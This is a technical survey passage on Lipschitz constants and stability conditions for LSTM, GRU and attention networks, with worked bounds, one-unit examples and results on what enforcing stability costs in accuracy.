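On the direct path from cell state to cell state, each step multiplies a disturbance by a forget gate, whose value is at most 1, so the disturbance can persist but not grow. It can grow only through the old hidden state and a recurrent weight matrix.

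Livi also considers a network whose gate is a fixed number $s$, with the update $h_t = (1-s)h_{t-1} + s\tilde{h}_t$. The derivative of this update has only a direct path and a candidate path. Multiplying the state by a constant is linear, so it causes none of these difficulties, which arise when a gate's value depends on the input and the state.

*Gating creates slow modes and controls phase-space complexity in GRUs and LSTMs* (2020) finds a similar asymmetry in large random LSTMs, where the input and output gates have roughly comparable effects on the eigenvalues of the one-step Jacobian, but the forget gate's effect is qualitatively different. However, this result is about eigenvalues, and a Lipschitz constant depends on norms.

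The division into paths also matters for training. *h-detach* (Kanuparthi, Arpit and colleagues, 2018) separates the gradient that stays in the cell state from the gradient that passes through earlier hidden states. Over many steps, the hidden-state gradient contains products of more and more weight matrices, so large weights make it much larger than the cell-state gradient. The method therefore blocks the hidden-state gradient at randomly chosen steps. On a task of copying symbols after a delay of 300 steps, it reached 100 percent accuracy, while ordinary training reached about 82 percent at best. Like gradient clipping, it changes only the training updates, so a certificate for the trained network still has to cover every path.

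### When the cell state is unbounded

Miller and Hardt remark that the LSTM's state update is not Lipschitz in the state unless the cell state is bounded. For example, suppose a one-unit LSTM has $U_f = 1$, and the frame and offset contribute nothing to the forget gate. Two states both have a cell value of 1,000, but their hidden values are 0.1 and −0.1. Their forget gates are about 0.525 and 0.475, so they keep about 525 and 475 of the cell value. Ignoring the new content, a difference of 0.2 in the old state produces a difference of 50 in the new cell state, a slope of 250. The slope is proportional to the cell value, so it would be 250,000 for a cell value of a million.

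States with such large cell values may never occur. Miller and Hardt prove a limit for networks that start from zero and receive bounded inputs. Bounded weights and inputs keep the forget gate's pre-activation, the number that goes into its sigmoid, below some finite value $a$. The gate then never exceeds $\bar{f} = \sigma(a) < 1$. Each step keeps at most the fraction $\bar{f}$ of the old value and adds at most 1, so

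$$|c_t| \le 1 + \bar{f} + \bar{f}^2 + \dots \le \frac{1}{1-\bar{f}}.$$

If the forget gate never exceeds 0.9, no cell value exceeds 10. Raising the gate's limit to 0.99 raises that bound to 100. *Learning to Remember More with Less Memorization* (2019) uses the same result to bound LSTM derivatives.

The bound can be large for ordinary weights. Because $1/(1-\sigma(a)) = 1 + e^a$, the bound is about 21 when the largest pre-activation $a$ is 3, 149 when it is 5, and 22,027 when it is 10. If the inputs are unbounded and the forget gate depends on the frames, $a$ is unbounded too. The forget gate can then come arbitrarily close to 1, and no single bound on the cell state holds for sequences of every length.

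### A finite constant at every fixed length

For a fixed starting state and a fixed number of steps $T$, the LSTM's output after $T$ steps has a finite global Lipschitz constant with respect to the frames, even if the frames are unbounded. This is stronger than the result of the earlier argument from continuous gradients, which gave a finite constant on each closed ball but allowed it to grow without limit as the ball expanded.

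The proof uses the fact that each cell value grows by at most 1 per step in absolute value. Kanuparthi and colleagues use the same fact to bound their cell-state gradient. It holds because the forget gate can't enlarge the old value and the entries of the new content $i_t \odot \tilde{c}_t$ lie between −1 and 1. So if $C_0$ is the largest absolute value in $c_0$, no entry of $c_t$ exceeds $C_0 + t$ in absolute value, however large the frames are.

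Now compare two runs from the same starting state. Let $\Delta$ denote the difference between them, and measure vectors by their largest entry and matrices by their largest absolute row sum. Splitting each product as in the product rule gives

$$
\begin{aligned}
\|\Delta c_t\| &\le \|\Delta c_{t-1}\| + (C_0 + t - 1)\,\|\Delta f_t\| + \|\Delta i_t\| + \|\Delta \tilde{c}_t\| \\
\|\Delta h_t\| &\le \|\Delta o_t\| + \|\Delta c_t\|
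\end{aligned}
$$

The gates are sigmoids of linear functions, so

$$\|\Delta f_t\| \le \tfrac{1}{4}\big(\|W_f\|\,\|\Delta x_t\| + \|U_f\|\,\|\Delta h_{t-1}\|\big).$$

The input and output gates satisfy the same inequality with their own weights, and so does the candidate without the factor 1/4.

Suppose no frame changes by more than $\varepsilon$. Both differences start at zero. If the differences after step $t-1$ are at most some finite multiple of $\varepsilon$, then by these inequalities the differences after step $t$ are too. After $T$ steps, the multiple depends on the weights, $C_0$ and $T$, but not on the frames. The scores are a linear function of $h_T$, so the margin also has a finite Lipschitz constant.

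The proof depends on the candidate's tanh. If the candidate were a ReLU, one frame could make the cell state arbitrarily large, and the derivative of the next cell state with respect to the next frame would be unbounded. The proof also requires a bound on the starting state $C_0$, without which it gives no single constant.

A Lipschitz constant can be finite but too large to be useful. For one unit with all eight weights equal to 1, no offsets and a zero initial state, the inequalities bound the change in the hidden state by $1.5\varepsilon$ after one step, $60\varepsilon$ after four and about $263{,}000\varepsilon$ after ten. The bound grows faster than exponentially because the limit on the cell state rises at every step, and the forget-gate term rises with it. The true constants may be far smaller than these upper bounds.

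*On Generalization Bounds of a Family of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2019) limits the cell state in another way. For bounded frames and a zero start, it bounds the $\ell_2$ norm of the cell state by a multiple of

$$\frac{\beta^t - 1}{\beta - 1},$$

where $\beta$ combines the largest gate values with the norm of $U_c$. The multiple is the norm of $W_c$ times the largest frame norm, so this bound can be better when the frames are small. But with a multiple of 1 and $\beta = 1.5$, it is about 6,650 after 20 steps, whereas the step count gives at most 20 per unit, or an $\ell_2$ norm of 200 for 100 units. The paper then derives Lipschitz constants with respect to the weights. Those limit how much the output changes when training alters the network, so they can't replace a constant with respect to the input.

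### The GRU and its reset gate

A GRU's state can't build up in this way. It is a weighted average of the old state and the candidate, so entries that start between −1 and 1 stay in that range for any input. *On the stability properties of Gated Recurrent Units neural networks* (Bonassi, Farina and Scattolini, 2020) proves that for bounded inputs, a state that starts outside this range enters it after finitely many steps.

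Under the convention used here, where $z_t$ multiplies the old state, the one-step Jacobian is

$$
\begin{aligned}
\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial h_{t-1}} = {}& D(z_t) + D\big((h_{t-1} - \tilde{h}_t) \odot z_t \odot (1-z_t)\big)\,U_z \\
&+ D\big((1-z_t) \odot (1-\tilde{h}_t^2)\big)\,U_h\,\Big[D(r_t) + D\big(h_{t-1} \odot r_t \odot (1-r_t)\big)\,U_r\Big]
\end{aligned}
$$

Livi attaches $z_t$ to the candidate instead, which exchanges $z_t$ and $1-z_t$.

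In the derivative, the update gate's slope is multiplied by the difference between the old state and the candidate. Where the two are equal, changing the gate doesn't change the new state. Their entries differ by at most 2, and the sigmoid's slope is at most 1/4, so the path through the update gate contributes at most $\|U_z\|/2$ to the norm of the derivative.

The reset gate adds the last term in the square brackets. A disturbance on this path passes through $U_r$ into the gate and then through $U_h$ into the candidate, so a single step multiplies two recurrent weight matrices, whereas each path through an LSTM step contains at most one. The reset term contributes at most $\|U_h\|\,\|U_r\|/4$. If $\|U_h\| = 2$ and $\|U_r\| = 8$, this bound is 4, compared with 2 for the ordinary path through the candidate. Bonassi and colleagues have the same extra term in their stability condition, although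 they call this gate the forget gate.

Moving the reset gate changes the term. In PyTorch's version, the gate multiplies $U_h h_{t-1}$ plus an offset, so the gate's slope is multiplied by that whole sum. The offset, which is not part of the formula above, can then add as much as a quarter of its size times $\|U_r\|$.

Adding the limits of all the paths gives a bound on one step that doesn't depend on $t$:

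$$1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\|U_z\| + \|U_h\|\left(1 + \tfrac{1}{4}\|U_r\|\right).$$

A change to the frame has no direct path, and on the reset path it enters through $W_r$ and then passes through $U_h$. The bound for the frame is therefore $\tfrac{1}{2}\|W_z\| + \|W_h\| + \tfrac{1}{4}\|U_h\|\,\|W_r\|$, which is also finite. So the fixed-length argument works for the GRU too, again without any limit on the frames, and the resulting bound grows at most exponentially with length.

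This sum treats $z_t$ and $1-z_t$ as if both could be 1. Since they add up to 1, the direct path and the candidate path form a weighted average, and we can replace their sum with the larger of the two:

$$\max\left\{1,\ \|U_h\|\left(1 + \tfrac{1}{4}\|U_r\|\right)\right\} + \tfrac{1}{2}\|U_z\|.$$

With all three norms equal to 1, the bound on one step falls from 2.75 to 1.75. Over ten steps, the bound on how much a disturbance to the starting state can grow falls from a factor of about 25,000 to about 270.

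### A forget gate with an old cell state of 100

The same kind of mistake matters much more in an LSTM. If a unit has an old cell state of 100, no new content and an output gate fixed at 1, its hidden value is $\tanh(100f)$, where $f = \sigma(a)$ is the forget gate and $a$ is its pre-activation. We want to know how fast this value can change with $a$.

The worst case of each factor, taken separately, is 100 for the old cell state, 1/4 for the sigmoid's slope and 1 for the tanh's slope, which gives a product of 25.

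These worst cases can't occur together. With $y = 100f$, the derivative is

$$100\,f(1-f)\,(1-\tanh^2 y) = y\,(1-f)\,(1-\tanh^2 y).$$

The sigmoid is steepest at $f = 0.5$, where $y = 50$ and tanh is so flat that the full derivative is about $4 \times 10^{-42}$. Tanh is steep only when $y$ is near zero, but then $f$ is tiny and so is the sigmoid's slope. The full derivative is $y(1-\tanh^2 y)$ multiplied by $1-f$. The first factor peaks at about 0.448, near $y = 0.77$, and the second only lowers it. The derivative therefore never exceeds about 0.45, and multiplying the separate worst cases overstates its maximum by a factor of about 56.

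Suppose the gate starts half open and the decision holds as long as the hidden value stays above 0.1. The margin is almost exactly 0.9. Dividing this margin by 25 certifies changes in $a$ of up to 0.036, and dividing it by 0.45 certifies changes of up to 2. The decision actually changes when $a$ falls by about 6.9.

The gap between the bound from separate worst cases and the true derivative grows without limit as the old cell state grows. At an old cell state of 1,000, that bound is 250, while the true derivative never exceeds 0.45. Adding new content $u$ between −1 and 1 doesn't change this much. For an old cell state of 100, $100f = y - u$, so the derivative is at most $(|y| + 1)(1-\tanh^2 y)$, which stays below 1.2. The same limit holds for every old cell state.

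This is consistent with Miller and Hardt's remark, which concerns the whole state. The new cell value is $100f$, and its slope with respect to $a$ reaches 25 at $f = 0.5$. The hidden value barely changes, but the cell value carries the change into the next step. If the next forget gate is 0.0154, it scales the cell value from 50 down to 0.77, where tanh is steep. The next hidden value then changes with the original $a$ at a rate of about 0.22. A nearly flat output at one step therefore doesn't show that the disturbance has disappeared from the state.

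Restricting the inputs to a smaller range can remove most of the error. If the forget gate lies between 0.3 and 0.7, the new cell value lies between 30 and 70. Tanh is nearly flat over that range, so multiplying the separate worst cases gives less than $10^{-24}$. Ko and colleagues call such coupling between gates and states cross-nonlinearity, and enclose the products between planes on bounded ranges.

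### Products that have no global constant

The recurrence $h_t = x_t h_{t-1}$ has no sigmoid to limit the multiplier. After $T$ steps the state is

$$h_T = h_0\,x_1 x_2 \cdots x_T.$$

The product of $h_0$ and the frames has no finite global Lipschitz constant when there are two or more steps and $h_0$ is nonzero. Its derivative with respect to one frame is the product of $h_0$ and all the other frames, which can be arbitrarily large.

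If the frames are restricted to a bounded set, the Lipschitz assumption holds again at each fixed length. When $|x_t| \le B$, the slope with respect to any frame is at most $|h_0|\,B^{T-1}$. For $h_0 = 1$, $B = 2$ and 20 steps, the slope can reach 524,288, so the assumption holds but the certified radii are tiny at inputs where the slope is large. If $B < 1$, the sum of the slopes over all frames stays below a fixed limit at every length.

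Linear attention is a recurrent model with the same problem. It turns each frame into a key $k_t$, a value $v_t$ and a query $q_t$, and adds up products of keys and values in a matrix:

$$S_t = S_{t-1} + v_t k_t^\top, \qquad y_t = S_t q_t.$$

The output after just one step is $v_1(k_1 \cdot q_1)$. A small change in the value $v_1$ changes the output by that amount times $k_1 \cdot q_1$, which can be arbitrarily large if keys are unbounded. Large values likewise amplify a change in the key $k_1$.

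If all keys, values and queries have $\ell_2$ norms of at most $B$, a finite constant exists again. Moving every key, every value and the final query by up to $\varepsilon$ changes the final output by at most about $3TB^2\varepsilon$ for small $\varepsilon$, which is $300\varepsilon$ when $B = 1$ and $T = 100$. Some growth with length is unavoidable, because $S_T$ has a norm of $T$ when every step adds the same product of unit vectors, and the output can then change $T$ times as much as the query.

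The softmax attention in transformers has no finite global Lipschitz constant either, but *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) reports that it is Lipschitz on a ball. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) considers this restriction minor in practice because the input space is finite and therefore bounded. A certificate for word vectors must also cover the points around and between them, but a single large enough ball contains all of these points.

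How large the inputs may be then decides how useful the constant is. For the form of attention that *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants* (2025) studies, the bound is

$$\max\{1,\ \|v\|\max(\|q\|, \|k\|)\},$$

which is 1 when queries, keys and values have unit norm and 100 when all their norms are 10.

A designer can also change the layer so that it needs no limit on its inputs. Brau and colleagues describe attention that scores pairs by negative squared distance instead of a dot product. This version is Lipschitz, but its bound gets worse as the sequence gets longer. Dividing every key by its own norm is risky because the slope of that division grows without bound near zero. Shortening only the vectors with an $\ell_2$ norm above 1, so that their norm becomes 1, avoids this problem because it never increases the distance between two vectors.

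### Hard gates and chosen words

A hard gate outputs 1 when its pre-activation is at least zero and 0 otherwise. If it multiplies an old state of 5, the product jumps by 5 at the threshold. The product is therefore not Lipschitz on a set of inputs that contains the jump, even if the set is bounded.

A jump in the gate need not cause a jump in the product. ReLU, for example, multiplies its pre-activation $a$ by a hard gate that opens at $a = 0$. The product, $\max(0, a)$, is continuous because $a$ is zero where the gate switches. An old state need not be zero where its gate switches, so the product of a hard gate and an old state can jump.

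The assumption does hold on a ball where no gate can switch. Suppose a gate's pre-activation is 0.6 and has a Lipschitz constant of 2. The gate then stays open for every perturbation smaller than 0.3. If the margin is 1 and has a Lipschitz constant of 4 while the gate is open, it stays positive for every perturbation smaller than 0.25. This is below 0.3, so 0.25 is a valid certified radius. In a recurrent network, this check has to cover every hard gate at every step, and a single pre-activation near zero can make the ball very small.

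A very steep sigmoid avoids the jump but helps little, because its Lipschitz constant, though finite, is still large. The gate $\sigma(1{,}000a)$ has a constant of 250, and multiplying the gate by an old state of 5 raises the constant to 1,250.

A jump also occurs when a network generates text by choosing the highest-scoring word at each step and feeding its vector back as the next frame. When two words tie for the highest score, an arbitrarily small change to the input can switch the choice, making the next frame jump from one word vector to the other. Bounding the frames does not remove this jump, because word vectors come from a finite list and are already bounded. Sampling words with a fixed random seed also produces jumps, but at different thresholds.

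Here too, a certificate can first prove that the choices don't change. Each choice is a classification with its own margin and radius. If the radii for three successive choices are 0.3, 0.05 and 0.4, and the final decision has a radius of 0.2 with those words held fixed, the certified radius for the whole run is 0.05. The second choice sets this limit even if it doesn't affect the final decision.

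Following both possible words can sometimes certify a larger radius. Suppose only one other word could win the second choice within a distance of 0.2. If the later choices and the final decision are safe up to 0.2 on both branches, and both branches reach the same decision, then 0.2 is a certified radius for that decision. Only each branch has to be Lipschitz, not the whole network. But 20 uncertain choices between two words can produce more than a million branches.

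Feeding back an average of the word vectors, weighted by their softmax probabilities, would remove the jump. Over a fixed number of steps, the whole computation of an LSTM or GRU then has a finite global Lipschitz constant. However, this changes the network, so its certificate doesn't apply to one that feeds back a single chosen word.

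## Conditions that give LSTMs and GRUs a constant valid at every length

An LSTM has a finite Lipschitz constant at every fixed length, but the bound derived above grows faster than exponentially with length. For one constant to hold at every length, each disturbance must fade quickly enough for the total effect to stay finite. In a vanilla RNN, $\|U\| < 1$ ensures this. In a gated network the multipliers depend on the state, so the conditions involve several recurrent matrices and the range of the inputs. Most of these conditions come from control engineering, where a network models a physical process and its predictions should recover from a wrong starting state.

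### Why a bound on the state isn't enough

A network is input-to-state stable if every run satisfies

$$\|h_t\| \le \beta(\|h_0\|,\, t) + \gamma\Big(\max_k \|x_k\|\Big),$$

where $\beta$ fades to zero over time and $\gamma$ is an increasing function that starts at zero. Versions for gated networks add a term for the offsets. Incremental stability, defined earlier, has the same form but bounds the difference between two runs.

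The network $h_t = \tanh(3\,x_t h_{t-1})$ has the first property and lacks the second. If no frame is larger than 1/6, each step at least halves the state. If some frame is larger, $6\max|x_k|$ exceeds 1, and the state never exceeds 1 after the first step. Either way,

$$|h_t| \le \frac{|h_0|}{2^t} + 6 \max_k |x_k|,$$

so the network is input-to-state stable.

If it starts at 1 and every frame after the first is 0.5, the update from the second step on is $\tanh(1.5h)$, as in the earlier one-unit network with zero input. The state therefore approaches 0.859 after a first frame of 0.01 and −0.859 after a first frame of −0.01. Making the first frames closer together only delays the separation. Input-to-state stability limits the distance between two states, since neither can be large, but it doesn't give the limit a certificate needs, which shrinks as the inputs approach each other.

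The incremental conditions below all give a $\gamma$ that is a fixed multiple of the input difference, and therefore a Lipschitz constant.

### Miller and Hardt's condition

Let $\bar f < 1$ be the largest value any forget gate can take. With a zero start, no cell value then exceeds $1/(1-\bar f)$. Give two runs the same frames, and measure vectors by their largest entry and matrices by their largest absolute row sum. The product rule gives

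$$
\begin{aligned}
\|\Delta c_t\| &\le \bar f\,\|\Delta c_{t-1}\| + \left(\frac{\|U_i\|}{4} + \frac{\|U_f\|}{4(1-\bar f)} + \|U_c\|\right)\|\Delta h_{t-1}\| \\
\|\Delta h_t\| &\le \|\Delta c_t\| + \frac{\|U_o\|}{4}\,\|\Delta h_{t-1}\|
\end{aligned}
$$

The direct path keeps up to a fraction $\bar f$ of the old cell difference. For the update to be a contraction, everything that passes through the old hidden state must therefore fit into the remaining $1-\bar f$:

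$$\frac{\|U_i\|}{4} + \frac{\|U_f\|}{4(1-\bar f)} + \frac{\|U_o\|}{4} + \|U_c\| < 1 - \bar f.$$

Miller and Hardt give each of the four terms a quarter of this budget, which produces separate limits:

- $\|U_i\|$ and $\|U_o\|$ must be below $1-\bar f$, because the sigmoid's slope of at most 1/4 already reduces their effect to a quarter.
- $\|U_c\|$ must be at most $(1-\bar f)/4$, because tanh can have slope 1.
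- $\|U_f\|$ must be below $(1-\bar f)^2$. The extra factor compensates for the old cell value, which multiplies any change in the forget gate.

The equal split is convenient for training, but a network that satisfies only the combined inequality is also a contraction.

In their experiments, Miller and Hardt clipped the frames to ±0.75 and limited the forget gate's weights and offset so that $\bar f$ was about 0.638. They then capped $\|U_f\|$ at 0.128, $\|U_i\|$ and $\|U_o\|$ at 0.36, and $\|U_c\|$ at 0.091. The last cap is slightly above a quarter of the 0.362 budget, but the four terms add up to at most 0.359.

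Their theorem for the $\ell_2$ norm is weaker. A vector's $\ell_2$ norm can be much larger than its largest entry, so they prove contraction only over several steps taken together, and the number of steps grows with the logarithm of the number of units. A certificate that measures the state by its largest entry avoids this complication.

### A two-by-two matrix

Terzi, Bonassi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Model Predictive Control with Long Short-Term Memory Networks*, track the cell and hidden differences separately instead of taking the larger of the two. Let $\bar i$, $\bar o$ and $\bar g$ be the largest absolute values of the input gate, output gate and candidate for the permitted inputs. Then $C = \bar i\,\bar g/(1-\bar f)$ bounds the cell state, provided that it starts within that bound. With $\ell_2$ norms for vectors and spectral norms for matrices, they prove

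$$
\begin{pmatrix} \|\Delta c_t\| \\ \|\Delta h_t\| \end{pmatrix} \le A \begin{pmatrix} \|\Delta c_{t-1}\| \\ \|\Delta h_{t-1}\| \end{pmatrix} + B\,\|\Delta x_t\|,
\qquad
A = \begin{pmatrix} \bar f & \alpha \\ \bar o \bar f & \bar o\alpha + \tfrac14 \tanh(C)\|U_o\| \end{pmatrix},
$$

where

$$\alpha = \tfrac14 C\,\|U_f\| + \bar i\,\|U_c\| + \tfrac14 \bar g\,\|U_i\|.$$

The vector $B$ has entries $\beta$ and $\bar o\beta + \tfrac14\tanh(C)\|W_o\|$, where $\beta$ is $\alpha$ with each $U$ replaced by the matching $W$. *Robust offset-free constrained Model Predictive Control with Long Short-Term Memory Networks* (Schimperna and Magni, 2023) restates these formulas but prints $\|U_c\|$ in the last term of $\alpha$, where the derivation gives $\|U_i\|$, so copying that version could produce an invalid constant.

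The network is incrementally stable if the spectral radius of $A$, the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues, is below 1. Eigenvalues weren't enough for vanilla RNNs, because the Jacobian changes from step to step. Here they are, because the same non-negative matrix bounds every step. If the starting states agree and no frame moves by more than $\varepsilon$, the differences never exceed

$$\varepsilon\,(I + A + A^2 + \dots)\,B = \varepsilon\,(I-A)^{-1}B.$$

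The second entry of $(I-A)^{-1}B$ is therefore a per-frame constant for the hidden state that holds at every length. Multiplying it by $\|v\|$, the norm of the margin's output weights, gives a constant for the margin.

Terzi and colleagues also write the condition as two inequalities in the weights, the second of which follows from the first. Together they reduce to

$$\frac{\bar o\,\alpha}{1-\bar f} + \frac14 \tanh(C)\,\|U_o\| < 1.$$

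The matrix can give a much better decay rate than a single norm. At the caps in Miller and Hardt's experiments, their inequality guarantees only that a disturbance is multiplied by at most 0.997 at each step, so the bound takes about 235 steps to halve. The corresponding matrix for the largest-entry norm has a spectral radius of 0.936, so in the long run its bound halves about every ten steps.

Terzi and colleagues train networks to meet the condition by adding a penalty for violations to the training loss. They trained a seven-unit LSTM this way to model a simulated chemical reactor, and its matrix had a spectral radius of 0.95. The recurrent matrices of all three gates had norms of about 0.01, compared with 0.4 for the candidate, so the gates were almost independent of the hidden state.

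### Checking one unit by hand

Suppose an LSTM has one unit, no biases, an initial state of zero and inputs between −1 and 1. Each gate has an input weight of 0.4 and a recurrent weight of 0.2. The candidate has an input weight of 1 and a recurrent weight of 0.3.

1. No gate's pre-activation exceeds 0.6, so $\bar f = \bar i = \bar o = \sigma(0.6) \approx 0.646$. The candidate is at most $\tanh(1.3) \approx 0.862$.
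2. The cell state is at most $C = 0.646 \times 0.862/0.354 \approx 1.57$.
3. The formulas give $\alpha \approx 0.315$ and $\beta \approx 0.889$, and therefore

$$A \approx \begin{pmatrix} 0.646 & 0.315 \\ 0.417 & 0.249 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad B \approx \begin{pmatrix} 0.889 \\ 0.666 \end{pmatrix}.$$

4. The spectral radius of $A$ is about 0.86, so the network is incrementally stable.
5. The second entry of $(I-A)^{-1}B$ is about 4.51.

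This network does not satisfy Miller and Hardt's condition, which requires $\|U_c\|$ to be at most 0.089. Even their combined inequality fails, with 0.54 on the left and 0.354 on the right.

Let the two classes have scores $h_T$ and 0, and let every frame be 0.5. The hidden state settles at about 0.345, which is the margin for long sequences. The certified radius is $0.345/4.51$, or about 0.076 per frame, however long the sequence.

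The true radius is 0.5. As long as every frame stays positive, the candidate, cell state and hidden state also stay positive. Lowering every frame by 0.5 makes them all zero, and the two classes tie. The certified radius is valid but about 6.5 times smaller than the true radius.

### The GRU condition

A GRU needs no bound on a cell state. Bonassi and colleagues again measure by largest entries and row sums. For frames and starting states between −1 and 1, their condition in the notation used here is

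$$\|U_h\|\left(\bar r + \tfrac14\|U_r\|\right) + \frac{1+\bar h}{4\,(1-\bar z)}\,\|U_z\| < 1,$$

where $\bar r$, $\bar z$ and $\bar h$ bound the reset gate, update gate and candidate.

The first term covers the paths through the candidate and the reset gate, and the second covers the path through the update gate. The factor $1+\bar h$ is the maximum distance between the old state and the candidate. The division by $1-\bar z$ arises because a step can keep a fraction $\bar z$ of the old difference, so all other contributions must total less than $1-\bar z$ of it for the difference to shrink. A GRU that can hold its state for a long time must therefore have a very small $\|U_z\|$ to meet the condition. In a network with several layers, it is enough for each layer to meet its own version of the condition.

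### Tighter bounds on the gates

These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a network that fails one may still be stable. *Lur'e-Postnikov Stability Analysis of Closed-Loop Control Systems* (2025) attributes the conservatism of the GRU condition to worst-case norm bounds and global Lipschitz constraints.

*Enhancing AI System Resiliency* (Yoshihara, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2025) tightens the bounds for LSTMs. The gate bounds allow for hidden values as large as 1, but they imply that no hidden value exceeds $\bar o\tanh(C)$. Using this smaller limit lowers the gate bounds, which lowers $C$ and the hidden-state limit, and the calculation can be repeated. In the one-unit example, the hidden-state limit falls from 1 to 0.59 after one round and eventually to 0.55. The Lipschitz constant falls from 4.51 to 3.24, which raises the certified radius from 0.076 to 0.107.

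The starting state has to lie within the smaller limits, as a zero state always does. In 20 randomly initialised LSTMs, 20 rounds reduced the spectral radius by 32 percent on average and brought it below 1 in every case. The reduction was notably smaller for LSTMs trained to predict the water level in a two-tank system.

Yoshihara and colleagues also keep the sign of each gate's offset. Terzi and colleagues use its absolute value, so an offset that pushes the forget gate towards closing counts as if it pushed the gate open.

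Some published LSTM conditions prove only input-to-state stability. Bonassi, Terzi and colleagues (2020), in *LSTM Neural Networks*, give one, and De Carli, Mazzoleni and colleagues (2025), in *Infinity-Norm-Based Input-to-State-Stable Long Short-Term Memory Networks*, give a simpler one with row sums:

$$\bar f + \bar i\,\|U_c\| < 1.$$

This condition is easy to check, but it isn't enough by itself for a robustness certificate. Consider one unit whose forget and output gates are fixed at 0.5 and whose offset fixes the candidate at 0.9. Let the input gate be $\sigma(20h_{t-1} + 10x_t - 5)$. Since $\|U_c\| = 0$, the left side is 0.5 and the condition holds. When every input frame is zero, the hidden state can rest at either 0.007 or 0.472. A single frame of 1 moves it from the lower value to the higher, where it stays. The effect of that frame never fades, which is impossible in an incrementally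 stable network.

De Carli and co-workers have since changed the architecture instead of constraining the weights. *Chaos-Free Networks are Stable Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) studies a gated network simpler than the LSTM, in which the candidate depends only on the current frame. In this paper, De Carli, Previtali and colleagues introduce the Decoupled-Gate Network, whose gates don't receive the hidden state either. Two runs with the same frames therefore have the same gate values, and the forget gate shrinks the difference between their states at every step. They prove that the network is incrementally stable for any weights. The reactor model above had moved towards the same design under its training penalty.

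### What the constraint costs

Miller and Hardt also ran their retraining experiment on LSTMs, with the limits above. These are results from 2018–19.

| Task | Measure | Unconstrained | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Music modelling | Negative log-likelihood (lower is better) | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| Slot filling, or labelling words in flight queries | F1 score (higher is better) | 95.1 | 94.6 |
| Predicting words | Perplexity (lower is better) | 95.7 | 113.2 |
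| Predicting characters | Bits per character (lower is better) | 1.4 | 1.9 |

Enforcing stability barely affects performance on the first two tasks but substantially worsens it on the language tasks. On character-level modeling, the stable LSTM reaches 1.9 bits per character, no better than a stable vanilla RNN. On word-level modeling, it keeps much of its advantage over the stable vanilla RNN, which has a perplexity of 143.5.

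These numbers probably overstate how much stability itself hurts performance. Miller and Hardt chose the hyperparameters for the unconstrained networks and didn't retune them for the stable ones. Their limits are also stricter than contraction requires. With the forget gate capped at 0.638, the direct path keeps only about 1 percent of a cell value after ten steps. A higher cap would preserve more but tighten the other limits. At $\bar f = 0.95$, for example, $\|U_f\|$ would have to be below 0.0025.

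More recent measurements come from models of physical systems, where enforcing stability usually reduces accuracy only slightly. Bonassi and colleagues trained three-layer GRUs on a simulated system of four water tanks. The fit, which is 100 percent for perfect predictions, averaged 97.05 percent with the stability penalty and 97.21 percent without it, but training took 640 epochs instead of 383. The unconstrained network was far from satisfying the condition. In a conference abstract on minimal gated units, a simplified GRU, De Carli, Previtali and Mazzoleni report incremental-stability conditions that don't reduce accuracy. De Carli and Mazzoleni's LSTM for an industrial oven outperformed unconstrained networks, although its penalty promoted only input-to-state stability.

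Yoshihara and colleagues found a trade-off between recovery time and prediction error. Recovery time is the number of steps until a network's output returns to normal after a faulty input. On the two-tank system, pushing the spectral radius further below 1 shortened the recovery time but increased the prediction error.

Extrapolating from these results to language is risky, because a text can depend on a word from hundreds of steps earlier. In 2,000 random simulations, Bonassi and colleagues found that their tank system appeared to be incrementally stable, and they suggest that the constraint does little harm because the system itself has that property.

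### Are unconstrained LSTMs stable on real data?

Miller and Hardt reply that the gap on language is partly illusory, because the unconstrained LSTMs already behave like stable ones on real text. To test this, they fed the models inputs from the training data and used gradient ascent to search for two hidden states whose distance grew as much as possible, running 1,000 ascent steps from each of 20 random starts. The largest growth factor they found was below 1 once they composed about 80 steps of the character model or 100 steps of the word model.

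Other evidence supports the same conclusion. The gradients of these networks vanished over long distances, and cutting off distant inputs barely affected performance. But during training, gradients reached back only 35 steps in the word models and 150 in the character models, so the networks had little opportunity to learn longer dependencies. The results may not extend to networks trained to use such dependencies.

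This test describes typical behaviour convincingly, but it certifies nothing because gradient ascent gives only a lower bound on the largest growth factor. It also used only inputs from the data, not perturbed word vectors. Miller and Hardt cite earlier experiments in which LSTM runs converged after about 70 steps, but only on sequences from the data.

Even a proof of contraction over 80 steps could leave a large constant. If a disturbance grew by 10 percent per step for 79 steps before collapsing on the 80th, it would reach about 1,860 times its original size. A certificate for a 79-step sequence would have to allow for this growth.

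Instability can also help on short sequences. When Miller and Hardt trained networks on short excerpts of music, unstable networks with an estimated one-step growth factor of about 3.5 predicted better than stable ones. With longer excerpts, the factor fell to about 1.5 and the advantage disappeared. If all inputs are short, a certificate needs a constant only for those lengths, and that constant may be acceptable even without contraction.

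### Forgetting and long memory

Suppose two sequences differ only in their first frame and must receive opposite labels, each with a margin of $m$. Changing that frame changes the margin function by $2m$, so the constant for the first frame must be at least $2m$ divided by the size of the change. In an incrementally stable network of the kind described here, this constant shrinks roughly like $\lambda^T$ over $T$ steps, for some $\lambda < 1$. At $\lambda = 0.936$, the factor is about 0.001 after 100 steps, so the margins must be tiny unless the output weights are huge. At $\lambda = 0.99$, the factor is 0.37 after the same number of steps.

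Moving $\lambda$ closer to 1 increases memory but reduces robustness. The sum $1 + \lambda + \lambda^2 + \dots$, which multiplies the per-frame constant, rises from about 16 to 100. Yoshihara and colleagues expect accuracy to fall further and their recovery estimates to become looser as tasks depend more on long memory.

If an LSTM or GRU is not contractive, the sum may grow without limit as the sequence gets longer, as with vanilla RNNs. *Decomposing Rank Reversals under Temporal Nonstationarity* (2026) notes the same problem in a bound that compares two LSTMs on the same inputs.

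For some tasks, no network that computes the answer exactly can have a constant valid at every length. The running total of $T$ numbers changes by $T\varepsilon$ when each number changes by $\varepsilon$, so any network that computes it exactly has a per-frame constant of at least $T$. An LSTM with a linear output layer can't compute it at every length, because its hidden values stay between −1 and 1 and its output is therefore bounded. *Your PID Is Already a Neural Network* (2026) compared 40 LSTMs with a controller that accumulates its input, and the controller's output exceeded the LSTMs' bounds after 56 to 897 steps. In a separate test of learning a running total, the median error was 2 to 7 percent on sequences of up to 128 steps, the longest used in training, but about 90 percent at 2,048 steps.

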